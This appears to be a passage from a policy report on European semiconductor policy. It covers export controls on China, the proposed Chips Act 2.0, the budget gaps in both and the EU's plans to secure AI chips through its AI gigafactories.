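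Even the final 16 points are not entirely due to them. Spending outside China fell from $79 billion in 2022 to $68 billion in 2024, partly because memory makers were in a slump. If that spending had stayed level, China's share in 2024 would have been about 38%. Chinese fabs were also stockpiling machines, which brings purchases forward but may not increase the total over a decade. The fall in ASML's Chinese sales since 2024 is consistent with stockpiling.

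Controls thus seem to have accelerated an expansion that China had already begun, and to have shifted it towards older nodes. The European Court of Auditors cites a forecast that China's share of world chip capacity will rise from 18% in 2020 to 22% in 2030, far less than its share of investment would suggest. That forecast dates from early 2024 and may prove too low, but some of China's chipmaking machines are in storage, and many of its new fabs will take years to run well.

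The damage to Europe depends on how many orders its subsidised plants lose. Suppose Chinese competitors took a fifth of the orders of ESMC's plant in Dresden. Germany would have to raise its share of the plant's cost from about 50% to 60%, or by about €1 billion, to restore the previous capital cost per wafer. Car makers may stay with ESMC even at a higher price, because they test chips for years before approving them and have just seen what happened to buyers who relied on China. Silicon carbide makers have less protection because Chinese suppliers have already pushed down the price of the wafers.

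Trade policy adds to the pressure. The United States has charged a 50% tariff on Chinese chips since January 2025, while the EU charges none, so some chips that can no longer be sold profitably in America may come to Europe. In effect, the United States restricts exports of advanced machines and also protects its market from the mature chips that China makes as a result, while Europe only restricts the machines.

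### Conditions on subsidies

A government can connect its subsidies to its export controls by attaching conditions to its grants. A company that accepts money under the US CHIPS Act may not substantially expand its production in China for ten years. It may add no more than 5% to the capacity of an existing advanced plant there, or 10% to that of an existing plant for older chips. It may build a new plant there for older chips only if at least 85% of the output goes into products used in China. If the company breaks the agreement, the government can reclaim the whole grant.

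These grant conditions can cover a company's investment decisions, including decisions to build plants with machines that anyone may buy. Export controls miss such decisions because a licence covers a machine or a piece of technology. However, the conditions bind only companies that want the money.

The Chips Act has no general limit of this kind. A company whose plant holds one of the Act's official statuses must show that foreign governments cannot prevent the plant from filling European priority orders, but the company may expand wherever it likes. In June 2023 STMicroelectronics and the Chinese company Sanan announced a joint silicon carbide plant in Chongqing, expected to cost $3.2 billion. Less than a year later the Commission approved €2 billion of Italian aid for STMicroelectronics' silicon carbide plant in Catania. STMicroelectronics had a sound commercial reason to build in Chongqing,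 because China is the largest market for electric cars and prefers local suppliers. But it was helping to build capacity in China for the same kind of chip that Italy was subsidizing in Europe.

If Europe copied the American limits, some of its chip makers might turn down grants rather than give up growth in China, since they earn more of their money from chips for cars and machines than American companies do. A narrower condition would let a subsidised company serve Chinese customers from a Chinese plant but make it repay aid if chips from that plant displaced output from its European one. To enforce this, governments would need reports on the plants, which the Act does not currently require companies to provide.

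### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

Europe's sacrifices make sense only if the controls work, and the evidence that they do is stronger for chipmaking machines than for chips. Without EUV machines, Chinese foundries make their best processors by exposing each layer several times, which lowers yields and raises costs. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year and 4% in 2026. Reuters reported the same month that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet made a working chip, and that the government's target for making one was 2028.

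Chinese developers have also reported a shortage of compute. DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that its V3.2 model had narrower world knowledge than leading American models because it was trained with less computing power. The explanation is plausible, and DeepSeek gave it in a technical report to account for a specific gap, though developers do have a reason to blame outside conditions for their models' weaknesses.

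Chinese models have nonetheless stayed close to the frontier. The research group Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that they had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. If the controls were meant to stop China from building capable AI, they have failed. But the gap is a poor measure of the controls' effect, because it also reflects talent and shared research, and nobody can observe how large it would have been without controls. Rankings of the best models do not measure the capacity to run a model for hundreds of millions of users, for which compute matters even more.

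Weak enforcement also makes the effect of the controls harder to judge. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, as AIAIAI.FYI reports. At an assumed 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. Chinese laboratories have therefore trained models under partial controls, so their success is weaker evidence against strict controls than it first appears.

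The American government has also loosened its own rules. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, though they were recorded as not shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The head of the export control bureau had pressed staff to approve exports of Nvidia's H200 faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in November 2026 despite the approvals (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)).

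These licences weaken the US government's case to the Dutch government. At an assumed $25,000 each, 879,000 processors would be worth about $22 billion, more than twice the annual sales that ASML could lose under the MATCH Act. A Chinese laboratory can use an imported processor immediately, whereas a DUV machine adds to China's supply of AI chips only after years and only in a skilled fab. The Dutch can fairly ask why they should give up machine sales while the United States licenses chip sales. American supporters of the bill would answer that Congress wrote it because lawmakers also distrust the Commerce Department's licensing.

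CSIS also objects that a sudden end to servicing ASML's equipment in China would hurt memory buyers everywhere. China's two large memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, depend heavily on that equipment, so their output would fall during a severe shortage. Memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. South Korean and American manufacturers could eventually buy the machines that Chinese ones did not, but they lack finished cleanrooms for them. European buyers would pay more in the meantime.

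## The proposed successor, Chips Act 2.0

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a law to replace the Chips Act. Chips Act 2.0 would let governments subsidise more kinds of company and allow the Commission to demand supply-chain data before a crisis. It would also create a way for the EU itself to help pay for factories. Its top priority would be a European foundry for advanced chips. But the proposal comes with almost no money, and Parliament and the Council were still at an early stage of work on it in December.

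### From Draghi to the proposal

Draghi published his report on European competitiveness in September 2024, the month Intel paused its plans for Magdeburg. He wanted more central funding and coordination of chip policy, which the Chips Act had mostly left to national governments. In March 2025, 54 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking for a second chips act, and the Netherlands and eight other countries formed the Semicon Coalition to press for one.

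On 29 September 2025, ministers from all 27 member states signed the coalition's declaration, which called for a stronger Chips Act aimed at prosperity, indispensability and resilience. "Indispensability" means making other countries need European products, as chip makers need ASML's machines, a goal that suits Dutch interests particularly well. The member states could agree more easily because a declaration commits no government to spend money. The next day the Dutch minister intervened at Nexperia, and the chip shortage that followed gave the Commission a new argument for stronger crisis rules.

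The European Commission had planned to publish its proposal in the first quarter of 2026, but in January its own quality reviewers rejected the supporting analysis. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in June, identifies two problems: Europe depends too much on other countries for chip design and manufacturing, and it is poorly prepared for a supply crisis.

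The Commission traces these problems to five causes, according to *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), an assessment by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). The causes are geopolitical tension, underdeveloped design and manufacturing, a lack of advanced facilities for start-ups, weak demand for advanced chips made in the EU, and too little information for public authorities. The first Act did least about demand, and the Commission now admits that the Act was "predominantly supply-driven".

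### Whom the new rules would bind

| Instrument | Failure of the first Act it answers | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Wider first-of-a-kind test | Suppliers could not tell whether they qualified | Companies that apply for the status; governments need not pay |
| Strategic projects | The Commission could not steer subsidies | The Commission, which must put the foundry first; nobody has to fund or build it |
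| Faster permits | Permits could take 18 months | National authorities |
| Regional label | Companies often chose sites by the size of the grant | Nobody |
| Grand challenges, demand forum and innovation procurement | New plants lacked European customers | Nobody |
| Security-of-supply declarations | Public buyers knew little about where their chips came from | Bidders, if the buyer asks; the Commission could make some buyers ask |
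| Measures for risk-prone sectors | Car makers fell outside the crisis rules | Nobody at first; the Commission could later order companies to act |
| Supply-chain platform | Officials and companies lacked an overview of the supply chain | Production plants with the new official status, which must join |
| Data requests before a crisis | The Commission could compel answers only in a declared crisis | Companies that have not joined the platform |

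The research pillar would change least. Lotito (2026), in *The European Chips Act*, counts the competence centres and the five pilot lines among the first Act's significant outputs, and the Commission wants to keep both. It would also add a programme for photonic chips. Pilot lines could charge small companies and universities less, which would answer the complaint that access costs too much, but they would not have to.

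### More companies eligible for aid

The first-of-a-kind test limits aid to plants that bring something new to the EU. Under the proposal, it would cover five kinds of project: chip factories, plants for chip-making equipment, plants for materials or equipment components, electronics assembly, and some chip design. A single status, "European semiconductor technology initiative", would replace the two existing ones.

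For equipment and materials, the new wording mostly confirms what the Commission already does, since it approved aid for Zeiss and several other suppliers in 2026. It would still help companies plan, because a rule in law is safer to rely on than a favourable decision about another company. Covering electronics assembly is a bigger step. This category includes printed circuit boards, which connect chips inside a device. The Global Electronics Association, whose members include makers of these boards, applauded the proposal (Read, *Global Electronics Association Commends the European Commission for Strengthening Technological Sovereignty*).

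Chip design would qualify under this test only in the stages close to manufacture. A start-up could receive aid for adapting its design to a factory's process and for making the first physical prototype, which is an expensive step at advanced nodes. Any aid for the years of design work before that would still have to follow the ordinary rules on research aid.

The most important change is in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. They would let a project similar to one that Europe already has pass the test if it were necessary to reduce excessive dependence on imports. Governments could subsidise a second or third plant for ordinary car chips, which would have been more useful in 2021 than a plant with a novel process. But almost any plant for mature chips reduces dependence on some foreign supplier, so governments could end up subsidising competing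 plants. The Commission would have to consider the risk of overcapacity in each case.

Companies could also obtain the status without receiving any subsidy, which would correct the fault that led the Commission to turn away a chip maker in 2024. The Commission would have three months to decide on the status, but this limit would not apply to its separate and much slower review of state aid. After granting the status, it would have to monitor each project's progress instead of relying on press releases, as it does now.

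### Who counts as domestic

Only "domestic" companies could hold the status, but the term also covers companies owned and controlled from any country that has a free-trade agreement, a customs union or a chip partnership with the EU, or that has signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have signed that agreement, so TSMC, Samsung and Intel would count as domestic. China has not signed it, so Nexperia, a Dutch company under Chinese ownership, would probably be excluded.

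The definition is sensible if the aim is to avoid dependence on China, and Europe could hardly get a leading-edge factory without one of those three manufacturers. It does much less for technological sovereignty. Applicants would have to show that they are reducing their dependence on "non-domestic" companies, but a plant that relied entirely on American software and Taiwanese packaging could meet this requirement.

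### Strategic projects and the open foundry

Strategic projects would let the Commission choose factories and help pay for them, which it cannot do under the first Act. The Commission would first set priority areas after consulting the European Semiconductor Board. The Chips Joint Undertaking would then invite bids and select projects for funding, and the Commission would designate those that met the law's criteria. A project would need to involve more than one member state, through either technical cooperation or public money. Good proposals that missed out on funding could still receive the designation, which would bring faster permits.

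Chips Act 2.0 would give top priority to an open foundry that makes advanced chips for outside customers. The European Commission wants it to combine a leading-edge process with advanced packaging in Europe, and suggests that pilot production could take place between 2030 and 2033. Including packaging is sensible, because a European fab without it would still depend on Taiwan.

The plan is weaker on customers. The foundry would have to "take into account" what potential buyers want, but the proposal does not make funding depend on signed orders. Germany made the same mistake with Intel. The EU could still require signed orders when it invites bids, and it would be wise to do so because European demand would fill little of such a plant's capacity.

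A clause in the proposal would also allow the foundry to be a network of sites in several countries. Putting the packaging plant in a different country would do little harm, since the industry already ships wafers between sites. Dividing wafer production would be expensive, because each site would need its own cleanrooms and experienced engineers. Governments that contribute money will want something built at home, so the clause makes the kind of compromise that Draghi warned against more likely.

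It is also unclear who would run the foundry. Strategic projects are open to "Union entities", with an exception for foreign companies that meet security conditions. No European company makes leading-edge chips, so the project would probably depend on that exception or on a European subsidiary of a foreign manufacturer.

### Permits and labels

Member states would have to decide on all the permits for a recognised project within 12 months of receiving a complete application. The company would apply once, through a single office, which would have 45 days to ask for anything missing. These duties are among the firmest in the proposal, but the articles on permits do not themselves provide for automatic approval if an authority is late.

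The European Commission bases its estimate of the benefit of faster permits on the finding that permitting and design take 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing countries. It assumes that a year's delay adds 5% to the cost of a project, so 7.5 months add 3.125%, or €625 million for a €20 billion plant. That saving is worthwhile but small compared with the other disadvantages of building in Europe. If a factory costs 45% more in the EU than in Taiwan, as IDC estimates, the same plant would cost about €13.8 billion there. Even if faster permits removed the whole delay, they would close only about a tenth of the €6.2 billion gap.

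The "European Semiconductor Region of Excellence" label would go to regions with a convincing ten-year plan for land, energy, water, skills and research. Preparing such a plan may be useful, since a chip factory needs all of these. But the label would bring no money, and officials would be allowed, but not required, to consider it when they award EU funds. The first Act's label for design centres had the same weakness, and the Commission never introduced it.

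### Measures to create demand

The Commission hopes to find customers for European chips in three ways. "Grand challenges" would fund large research projects that bring chip developers together with the industries that might buy from them, for example to develop more energy-efficient AI chips. A demand forum would let buyers describe what they need and chip makers show what they can offer. The Chips Joint Undertaking would help public bodies in different countries buy innovative systems together.

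Joint public purchasing is probably the most useful of these, because an order gives a young company revenue and a first customer to show other buyers. SiPearl gained both from the JUPITER supercomputer. But no car maker, telecom company or public body would have to buy anything. A forum can help suppliers and buyers find deals that benefit both, but it cannot make European chips cheaper or lead data-centre operators to replace software written for Nvidia's processors.

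From one year after the law takes effect, a public body buying equipment for a critical service could also require bidders to submit a security-of-supply declaration. The declaration would list the chip suppliers and assess how vulnerable the supply is to disruption. The buyer could then favour bidders with safer supply chains. It could make exceptions if there were too few bidders, the cost was disproportionate or the alternatives were technically incompatible.

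The declarations would be voluntary at first. If the Commission found that its recommendations had too little effect, it could specify which public authorities must demand the declarations and for which products. Under the broad definition of "domestic", a server with Nvidia processors made by TSMC would contain chips from domestic companies, so the rule would do little for a European rival such as VSORA. It would mainly push public buyers away from Chinese suppliers.

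### Second suppliers and stocks

The Commission could order companies in sectors it names as "risk-prone" to find a second supplier or build up stocks. Of the proposal's powers, this one could affect private companies most, but it has attracted little notice. The recitals mention car making, data centres and industrial automation as well as energy and defence. The Commission would first advise companies on how to assess their supply risks, and could issue orders if that did not work.

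This would extend protection to car makers, whom the first Act's crisis rules left out. Stocks would also have helped more in the Nexperia dispute than any of the Act's crisis powers. Nexperia's transistors are cheap and stay in use for years, so a car maker could store several months' supply at little cost. A data-centre operator would lose a lot of money by storing AI processors, because they are expensive and soon out of date.

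A second supplier offers less protection than it appears to if both suppliers package their chips in the same country. Officials would therefore have to examine the whole supply chain before ordering companies to diversify. They would also need to phase in any requirement to stockpile chips, because a whole industry buying at once would cause the shortage the stockpiles were meant to prevent.

### Data before a crisis

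Under the proposal, the Commission could require companies to provide information before the Council declared a crisis. A national authority would first warn the Commission of a likely disruption. The Commission would then convene the European Semiconductor Board and could send its requests after the Board gave its advice. Companies that withheld information or gave false answers could face fines.

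The Commission would also help industry set up a platform that models the semiconductor supply chain. Companies would contribute data, and each would see only its own data and anonymous summaries of everyone else's. In return, they would receive early warnings and stress-test results, whereas the Commission now does not share most of its monitoring results. The platform could not answer requests from foreign governments unless EU or national law required it to.

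Companies that join the platform would not have to answer individual requests before a crisis. This exemption gives them a strong reason to join, but it would weaken the new power. The platform would give the Commission combined figures, from which it could not tell whether a particular ventilator maker has two weeks' stock or ten. If the companies with the best data all joined, the Commission could question them directly only after the Council had declared a crisis, so the Council might again have to make that decision without some of the evidence it needs.

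The European Commission also contradicts itself on this point. In its discussion of fundamental rights, it assures companies that it can request information only after a crisis has begun, but one of the proposal's main new features is that it could also do so before a crisis. Parliament and the Council should make clear in the text when the Commission can request information, because a company facing a fine would raise the contradiction.

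The cost to companies looks modest. The Commission estimates that a large company would need up to ten working days, or about €2,783, to answer a request, and that a request to every company concerned would cost €1.34 million in total. That works out to about 480 companies and less than €280 a day, which is low for work that would involve lawyers and supply-chain specialists. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be very small compared with the cost of another chip shortage.

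The proposal would keep the legal test for declaring a crisis and the outline of the three crisis powers. The Commission promises a manual by mid-2027 that will set out who does what before and during a crisis.

### The analysis behind the proposal

The Commission compared three options in its impact assessment. The first was to leave the Act as it was. The second was to improve general conditions, with more support for research and skills, and rely on foreign companies to bring leading-edge production to Europe. The third, which the Commission chose, was to do all this and also put EU money into strategic projects. None of the options matches the German Marshall Fund's advice to concentrate on fields in which other countries already depend on Europe, so the assessment does not show whether following that advice would achieve more for the same money.

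According to EPRS, the Commission modelled the economic, social, regional and environmental effects, and relied on qualitative judgement where it could not model them. EPRS would have liked more detail on the limits of the data. It also found that the assessment had no operational objectives and did not seem to fully apply the usual standard that objectives should be specific and measurable. The Commission expects small companies to gain from higher demand and new markets, but that expectation rests largely on measures that do not require anyone to buy.

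The toughest criticism came from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments. On 28 January 2026 it gave the first version a negative opinion. It asked how much capacity Europe has and how much it needs, for mature and leading-edge chips separately. It also asked what degree of sovereignty the Commission was seeking for each type of chip, what the measures would cost, and how they would work together. The European Court of Auditors had asked similar questions about the first Act.

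The Commission revised the assessment, and the reviewers approved it with reservations on 30 March. They still found too little detail on the measure to encourage the use of trusted chips, and no clear explanation of how support for supply and support for demand would reinforce each other. They also thought the Commission had not properly analysed the risk of inefficient spending. This last reservation is serious, because the first Act has already produced a stalled project in Crolles and large differences in the share of costs that governments cover. Still, the second proposal is better prepared than the first, because the Commission skipped this procedure in 2022.

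### What happens to the 20% target

The 20% target remains in the separate Digital Decade programme, which the Commission planned to review in June 2026, but the proposal does not repeat it as a goal of its own. The Commission writes that the new law should help equip the EU to meet its 2030 target. This is implausible because, even on the Commission's own schedule, the advanced foundry would begin pilot production in 2030 at the earliest, and a pilot run adds almost nothing to market share.

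The proposal sets no new numerical target to replace the 20%. The Commission intends to judge success by "evidence of strengthened security of supply", including the EU's share of world production and changes in market concentration. This better describes what Europe needs, since a country can be secure with a small market share if it has several reliable suppliers. But without target values or dates, it will be hard to say in 2030 whether the policy is working. A full evaluation is due four to five years after the law begins to apply.

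Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, called the 20% target overambitious in *Chips Act 2 From Crisis to Strategic Vision*, written before the proposal. It also complained that nobody was clearly responsible for carrying out the first Act, and it wanted industry to have a proper role in the European Semiconductor Board. The proposal is unlikely to satisfy Orgalim on that last point, since it would only have an industry alliance report to the Board at least once a year and let companies attend some sub-groups as observers.

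### A law without a budget

The proposal provides about €70 million for the supply-chain platform and some money for additional Commission staff. The European Commission says it can request the budgets for strategic projects and the research pillar after 2027 "only … at a later stage". The proposal's articles guarantee support for the research pillar only until the current EU budget ends in 2027.

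Everything else depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. Strategic projects would draw on a new European Competitiveness Fund, proposed by the Commission in July 2025, which must also pay for other industries. All 27 governments must agree on the overall budget, and Parliament must consent. Chip companies therefore have to lobby separately for the law and for its funding.

The industry association SEMI's *European Policy Brief April 2026* (2026) reported that the draft position of Parliament's industry committee on the fund included a new instrument to carry successful EU research into commercial production, in fields including chips. This could help bring pilot-line technology into factories. A month later, SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026) described a leaked draft of the Chips Act proposal that extended state aid to the whole value chain. The final version kept the extension, which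 benefits the equipment and materials suppliers among SEMI's members.

In November, the European chip makers' association, ESIA, was still calling for separate, protected chip budgets in both the Competitiveness Fund and Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme (*Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034*, 2026). It also wants the EU to align its funding and timetables with those of national governments. Protected budgets would help companies plan, but they would also tie up money that the EU might later want to spend on something more urgent.

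ESIA also opposes rigid limits on moving publicly funded technology between branches of the same company. Its members operate worldwide, so strict limits would hamper ordinary work. But the EU has good reason to want some control, as STMicroelectronics' joint plant in Chongqing showed. ESIA proposes instead to judge each company by the research and manufacturing it does in Europe and to add enforceable security safeguards, which seems a reasonable basis for a compromise.

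If the fund ends up small, much of Chips Act 2.0 could still operate. Governments could subsidise suppliers, authorities could speed up permits, and the Commission could collect better data. But the advanced foundry could not go ahead without a very large contribution from elsewhere. National governments would again have to provide most of the money, and those with the largest budgets would have the most influence over what gets built and where. The German Marshall Fund's warning that the Commission is attempting too much with too little applies most directly to the foundry.

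### Where the proposal stands

Parliament and the Council must both approve the law, and each can amend it. Parliament's Committee on Industry, Research and Energy is responsible for the proposal. BILL (2026), an automated legislative tracker, still listed it at first reading on 19 November. By early December there was no public sign that Parliament or the Council had adopted a negotiating position. The Committee of the Regions, which only advises, had scheduled a vote on its opinion for 2 and 3 December.

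The first Act took 14 months from proposal to political agreement and another five to enter into force. At the same pace, negotiators would reach a deal on Chips Act 2.0 in August 2027, and the law would take effect in January 2028, the first month of the new EU budget. The Commission would then have to invite bids for the foundry, choose a consortium and approve any national aid. Since a chip plant takes four to five years to build, pilot production in 2030 looks unachievable, and even 2033 would require a quick decision on who will build the plant and who will buy its chips.

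## Making, buying or hosting AI chips

American vendors supplied 96% of the AI chips sold in the EU in 2024, and TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan. A European data centre can therefore expand only while the US government allows the sale and the chips can leave Taiwan. The advanced foundry proposed in Chips Act 2.0 could hardly reduce this dependence before 2033. In the meantime, the EU is relying mainly on hosting. It wants companies to build up to seven publicly supported AI gigafactories, and nearly all the processors in them will be imported.

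### Six ways to secure supply

Three events could leave a government without new AI chips: an export ban, a blockade of Taiwan, or a market shortage in which richer buyers take most of the output. The table compares six ways to prepare for them. The costs are rough estimates. The export ban considered here is American, because American companies sell most of the AI chips Europe buys.

| Option | Cost | Time until it delivers | Left under a US export ban | Left under a blockade of Taiwan | Left in a market shortage |
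|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge fab at home | $20–30 billion, plus support until it has customers | 7 years or more | Some wafers, but no American designs | Wafers, but few finished AI chips | Priority for local buyers, if they can get memory and packaging |
| Design at home, manufacture abroad | Hundreds of millions of euros per chip generation | 3–5 years | Nothing, if the ban covers foreign foundries | Nothing from Taiwan | Little, because small customers wait longest |
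| Chips in data centres at home | €4–5 billion per large site | About 2 years | Installed chips | Installed chips | Installed chips |
| Rented capacity abroad | Over $1 billion a year for a similar site | Weeks or months | Nothing, if the ban covers remote use | What the contract guarantees | What the contract guarantees |
| Stockpile of processors | $400 million for 10,000 | Months | Spares for a few years | Spares for a few years | Spares for a few years |
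| Agreement with a supplier state | Concessions on trade and security | Months to sign, longer to deliver | Nothing, if that state imposes the ban | A share of what is left | Priority, if the agreement names quantities |

A domestic fab is the most expensive and slowest option, and it would still need foreign design software, memory and packaging. The fab could keep making existing chips for years without design software, but without memory it could not supply any processors for training large models. It would be most useful in a market shortage, when memory and packaging are scarce but still on sale and a government could reserve some of the fab's output for essential services.

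Designing chips in Europe and having them made abroad is much cheaper than also making them there, and European companies such as Axelera and VSORA already do it. This would help if the United States restricted only finished American chips. But the United States could also stop TSMC from making chips designed in Europe. In 2020 it stopped TSMC from making processors designed by the Chinese company Huawei, on the grounds that TSMC's factories use American technology.

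Renting is the fastest option. At an assumed $2 an hour each, 75,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors would cost about $1.3 billion a year. After roughly four years, the rent would equal the cost of building a large site in Europe, although a site's owner also has to pay for electricity and staff. Renting suits a government that does not know how much computing power it will need. But rented computing power is also the easiest supply to cut off, because the provider only has to close an account. The United States already has a legal way to cut it off, because its rule of November 2026 treats remote use of powerful AI chips as an export.

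### What installed chips protect

Chips already running in a European data centre remain available in all three situations if Europeans operate the site. A hospital or ministry could keep using its existing AI models whatever happened in Washington or the Taiwan Strait. No other option offers this much protection within two years.

But this protection weakens with time. If 5% of a site's processors failed permanently each year, a site that began with 100,000 would have about 86,000 left after three years, enough for most of its existing services. But if computing capacity elsewhere doubled every year, the site's capacity relative to the rest of the world would by then have fallen to about a tenth of its original level, too little to train competitive models. The German Marshall Fund also notes that the processors used for training have short lives, so data centres constantly need replacements.

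A stock of spare processors could cover the failures. Spares have to match the machines already installed, so their age matters less than that of processors stored for future growth, which soon go out of date. At an assumed $40,000 each, 10,000 spares would cost $400 million, less than a tenth of the cost of a large site, and would replace about two years of failures. Stockpiling for growth would cost far more, because the same site would need another 100,000 processors in the first year alone to keep up with world capacity that doubles every year.

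### The seven gigafactories

The Commission first invited expressions of interest in gigafactories in 2025 and received 76, for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). An expression of interest does not commit the respondent to building anything, and the formal call for tenders opened only on 30 July 2026. The call is run by EuroHPC, the partnership through which the EU and national governments buy supercomputers. Eighteen member states have signed up to buy computing time together with EuroHPC, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*.

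Earlier plans were for 100,000 chips per site, but EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) allow 75,000 at four of the seven sites. The specifications measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would do the same work.

| | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size when the site opens | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
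| Power for computing after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| Maximum EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Maximum EU money per site, expansion | €400 million | €800 million |

At full size the seven sites would have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 24,000 in JUPITER, the EU's most powerful AI supercomputer. They would need fewer actual processors, for example 240,000 if each did the work of 2.5 H100s. Together the gigafactories would more than double the EU's AI computing power, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026).

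The EU and national governments will buy computing time from a gigafactory for five years once it is running, but the companies behind it have to raise the money to build it themselves. If it never opens, governments owe it nothing. This arrangement avoids a weakness of the Chips Act, under which the Commission still counts the full cost of the stalled Crolles project as investment.

Most of the public money for the EU's AI gigafactories is uncertain. The EU has committed only €1 billion, which national governments must at least match, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget that begins in 2028. Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that the Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion, but the planned total of EU and national money is now €10 billion. A company that borrows to build a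 full-size site therefore cannot yet know whether its largest public customer will pay for more than the first phase.

### How much would pay for imported chips

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen put the cost of the seven gigafactories at about €30 billion in Dublin on 13 November 2026, according to Xinhua. That is roughly €4.3 billion each, in line with EuroHPC's estimate of at least €4 to 5 billion.

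The EU funding rules allow a first estimate of how much of this would go on computing equipment. The EU may contribute at most 17% of a site's spending on this equipment. To receive the full €500 million, a medium site must spend at least €2.9 billion on it, about two-thirds of the average cost. If all seven sites spent the same proportion, the total would be about €20 billion.

Estimating the cost from the number of processors gives a lower figure. At $55,000 each, including servers and networking, 240,000 processors for the sites would cost about $13 billion (€11.5 billion). The gap between the two estimates suggests that companies would have to build sites well above the minimum size to receive all the EU money on offer.

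Most of this equipment would be imported, though some could be assembled in Europe. The Czech company České Radiokomunikace, which wants to build a gigafactory near Prague, plans to use Nvidia servers assembled in Pardubice, Sedlák reports. But the processors and memory, which account for most of a server's value, would still come from abroad. The gigafactories could spend about as much on imported technology as the Commission has approved in state aid for chip plants, which is €15.3 billion.

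The official totals are also hard to reconcile with the funding rules. To receive its full €1 billion from the EU, a large site would have to spend €5.9 billion on computing equipment, which is more than the estimated cost of a whole site. For all seven sites to receive their full EU funding, they would have to spend €29.4 billion on equipment, leaving almost nothing of the €30 billion for buildings and power supplies. Either the programme will cost much more than €30 billion or the EU will contribute less than the advertised €5 billion.

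### Selection and delays

EuroHPC will rank the bids with the help of independent experts and offer contracts in that order until the budget runs out. Each site must be in the EU and be led by a European-controlled company. The evaluation also covers finances, likely customers, energy supply and the price of computing time. *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) lists Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain as backers of the largest sites. At least two of these five countries will lose unless some of them share a project, because there are only three places.

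By early December 2026 EuroHPC had not selected any AI gigafactory sites. Bids were originally due on 12 November, but in October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December because none had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids in October proves little by itself, since bidders often wait until the last days, but two more extensions followed. The deadline for medium sites is now 4 February 2027 because some governments had not yet approved their contributions, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for large sites is now 30 December 2026, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). One bidder for a large site is a Spanish group that includes the national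 and Catalan governments, Banco Santander and Telefónica.

The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027. A site must open within 18 months of signing its contract, so one that signs in mid-2027 would have until the end of 2028. The Commission's target is mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Expansion to full size can begin only when money from the next EU budget is available and may then take another year, so full capacity before 2029 is unlikely. That is slow for a data centre but still several years ahead of any European fab for advanced chips.

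### Who would control the computing power

EuroHPC wants the gigafactories to be "sovereign", meaning under European control and protected from foreign law. Qualified staff in the EU must run the core systems, and data from those systems must stay there. Bidders should also be running a European-controlled software stack within four years of opening. They may propose European chips but do not have to use any. These conditions would help in an export ban, because European staff could keep the machines running if American technicians left.

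The processors themselves, however, remain subject to American law whatever a contract says, including its rules on Chinese customers. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give the gigafactories access to hardware. The letters may help in a market shortage, but the companies cannot promise deliveries that the US government forbids.

EuroHPC also lets American cloud companies rent capacity as major customers, and the services they sell from it may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. Open Future, which works on digital policy, argues that the companies able to fill such large sites are probably the ones Europe wants to depend on less. The criticism is fair, but a half-empty data centre would be a poor alternative. The operator must still screen all users, including the cloud companies' users, and bidders must show how they will attract more European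 customers over time. Giving the operator a right to take back rented capacity in a crisis would be a better safeguard, because an American cloud company could otherwise stop serving European users while still holding the chips.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act and the 15% proposal

The gigafactory programme covers seven sites. The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act and Chips Act 2.0 together, as part of a package on technological sovereignty. The Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to encourage data centre construction across the EU. The EU relies on other countries for over 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026).

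The Commission also hopes that the operators of these data centres will buy European chips. SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026) describes the two proposals as closely connected, because Chips Act 2.0 would support chip production and the cloud law would create demand. This link is weak for AI processors because operators will buy whatever runs their customers' software best, which today usually means Nvidia. According to the Commission's own analysis, cited by Open Future, operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because these companies offer the fastest return. The law could therefore give Europe many more AI chips without creating customers for a European AI chip maker. European producers of power chips would gain more, since data centres and the grids that supply them need many of these chips.

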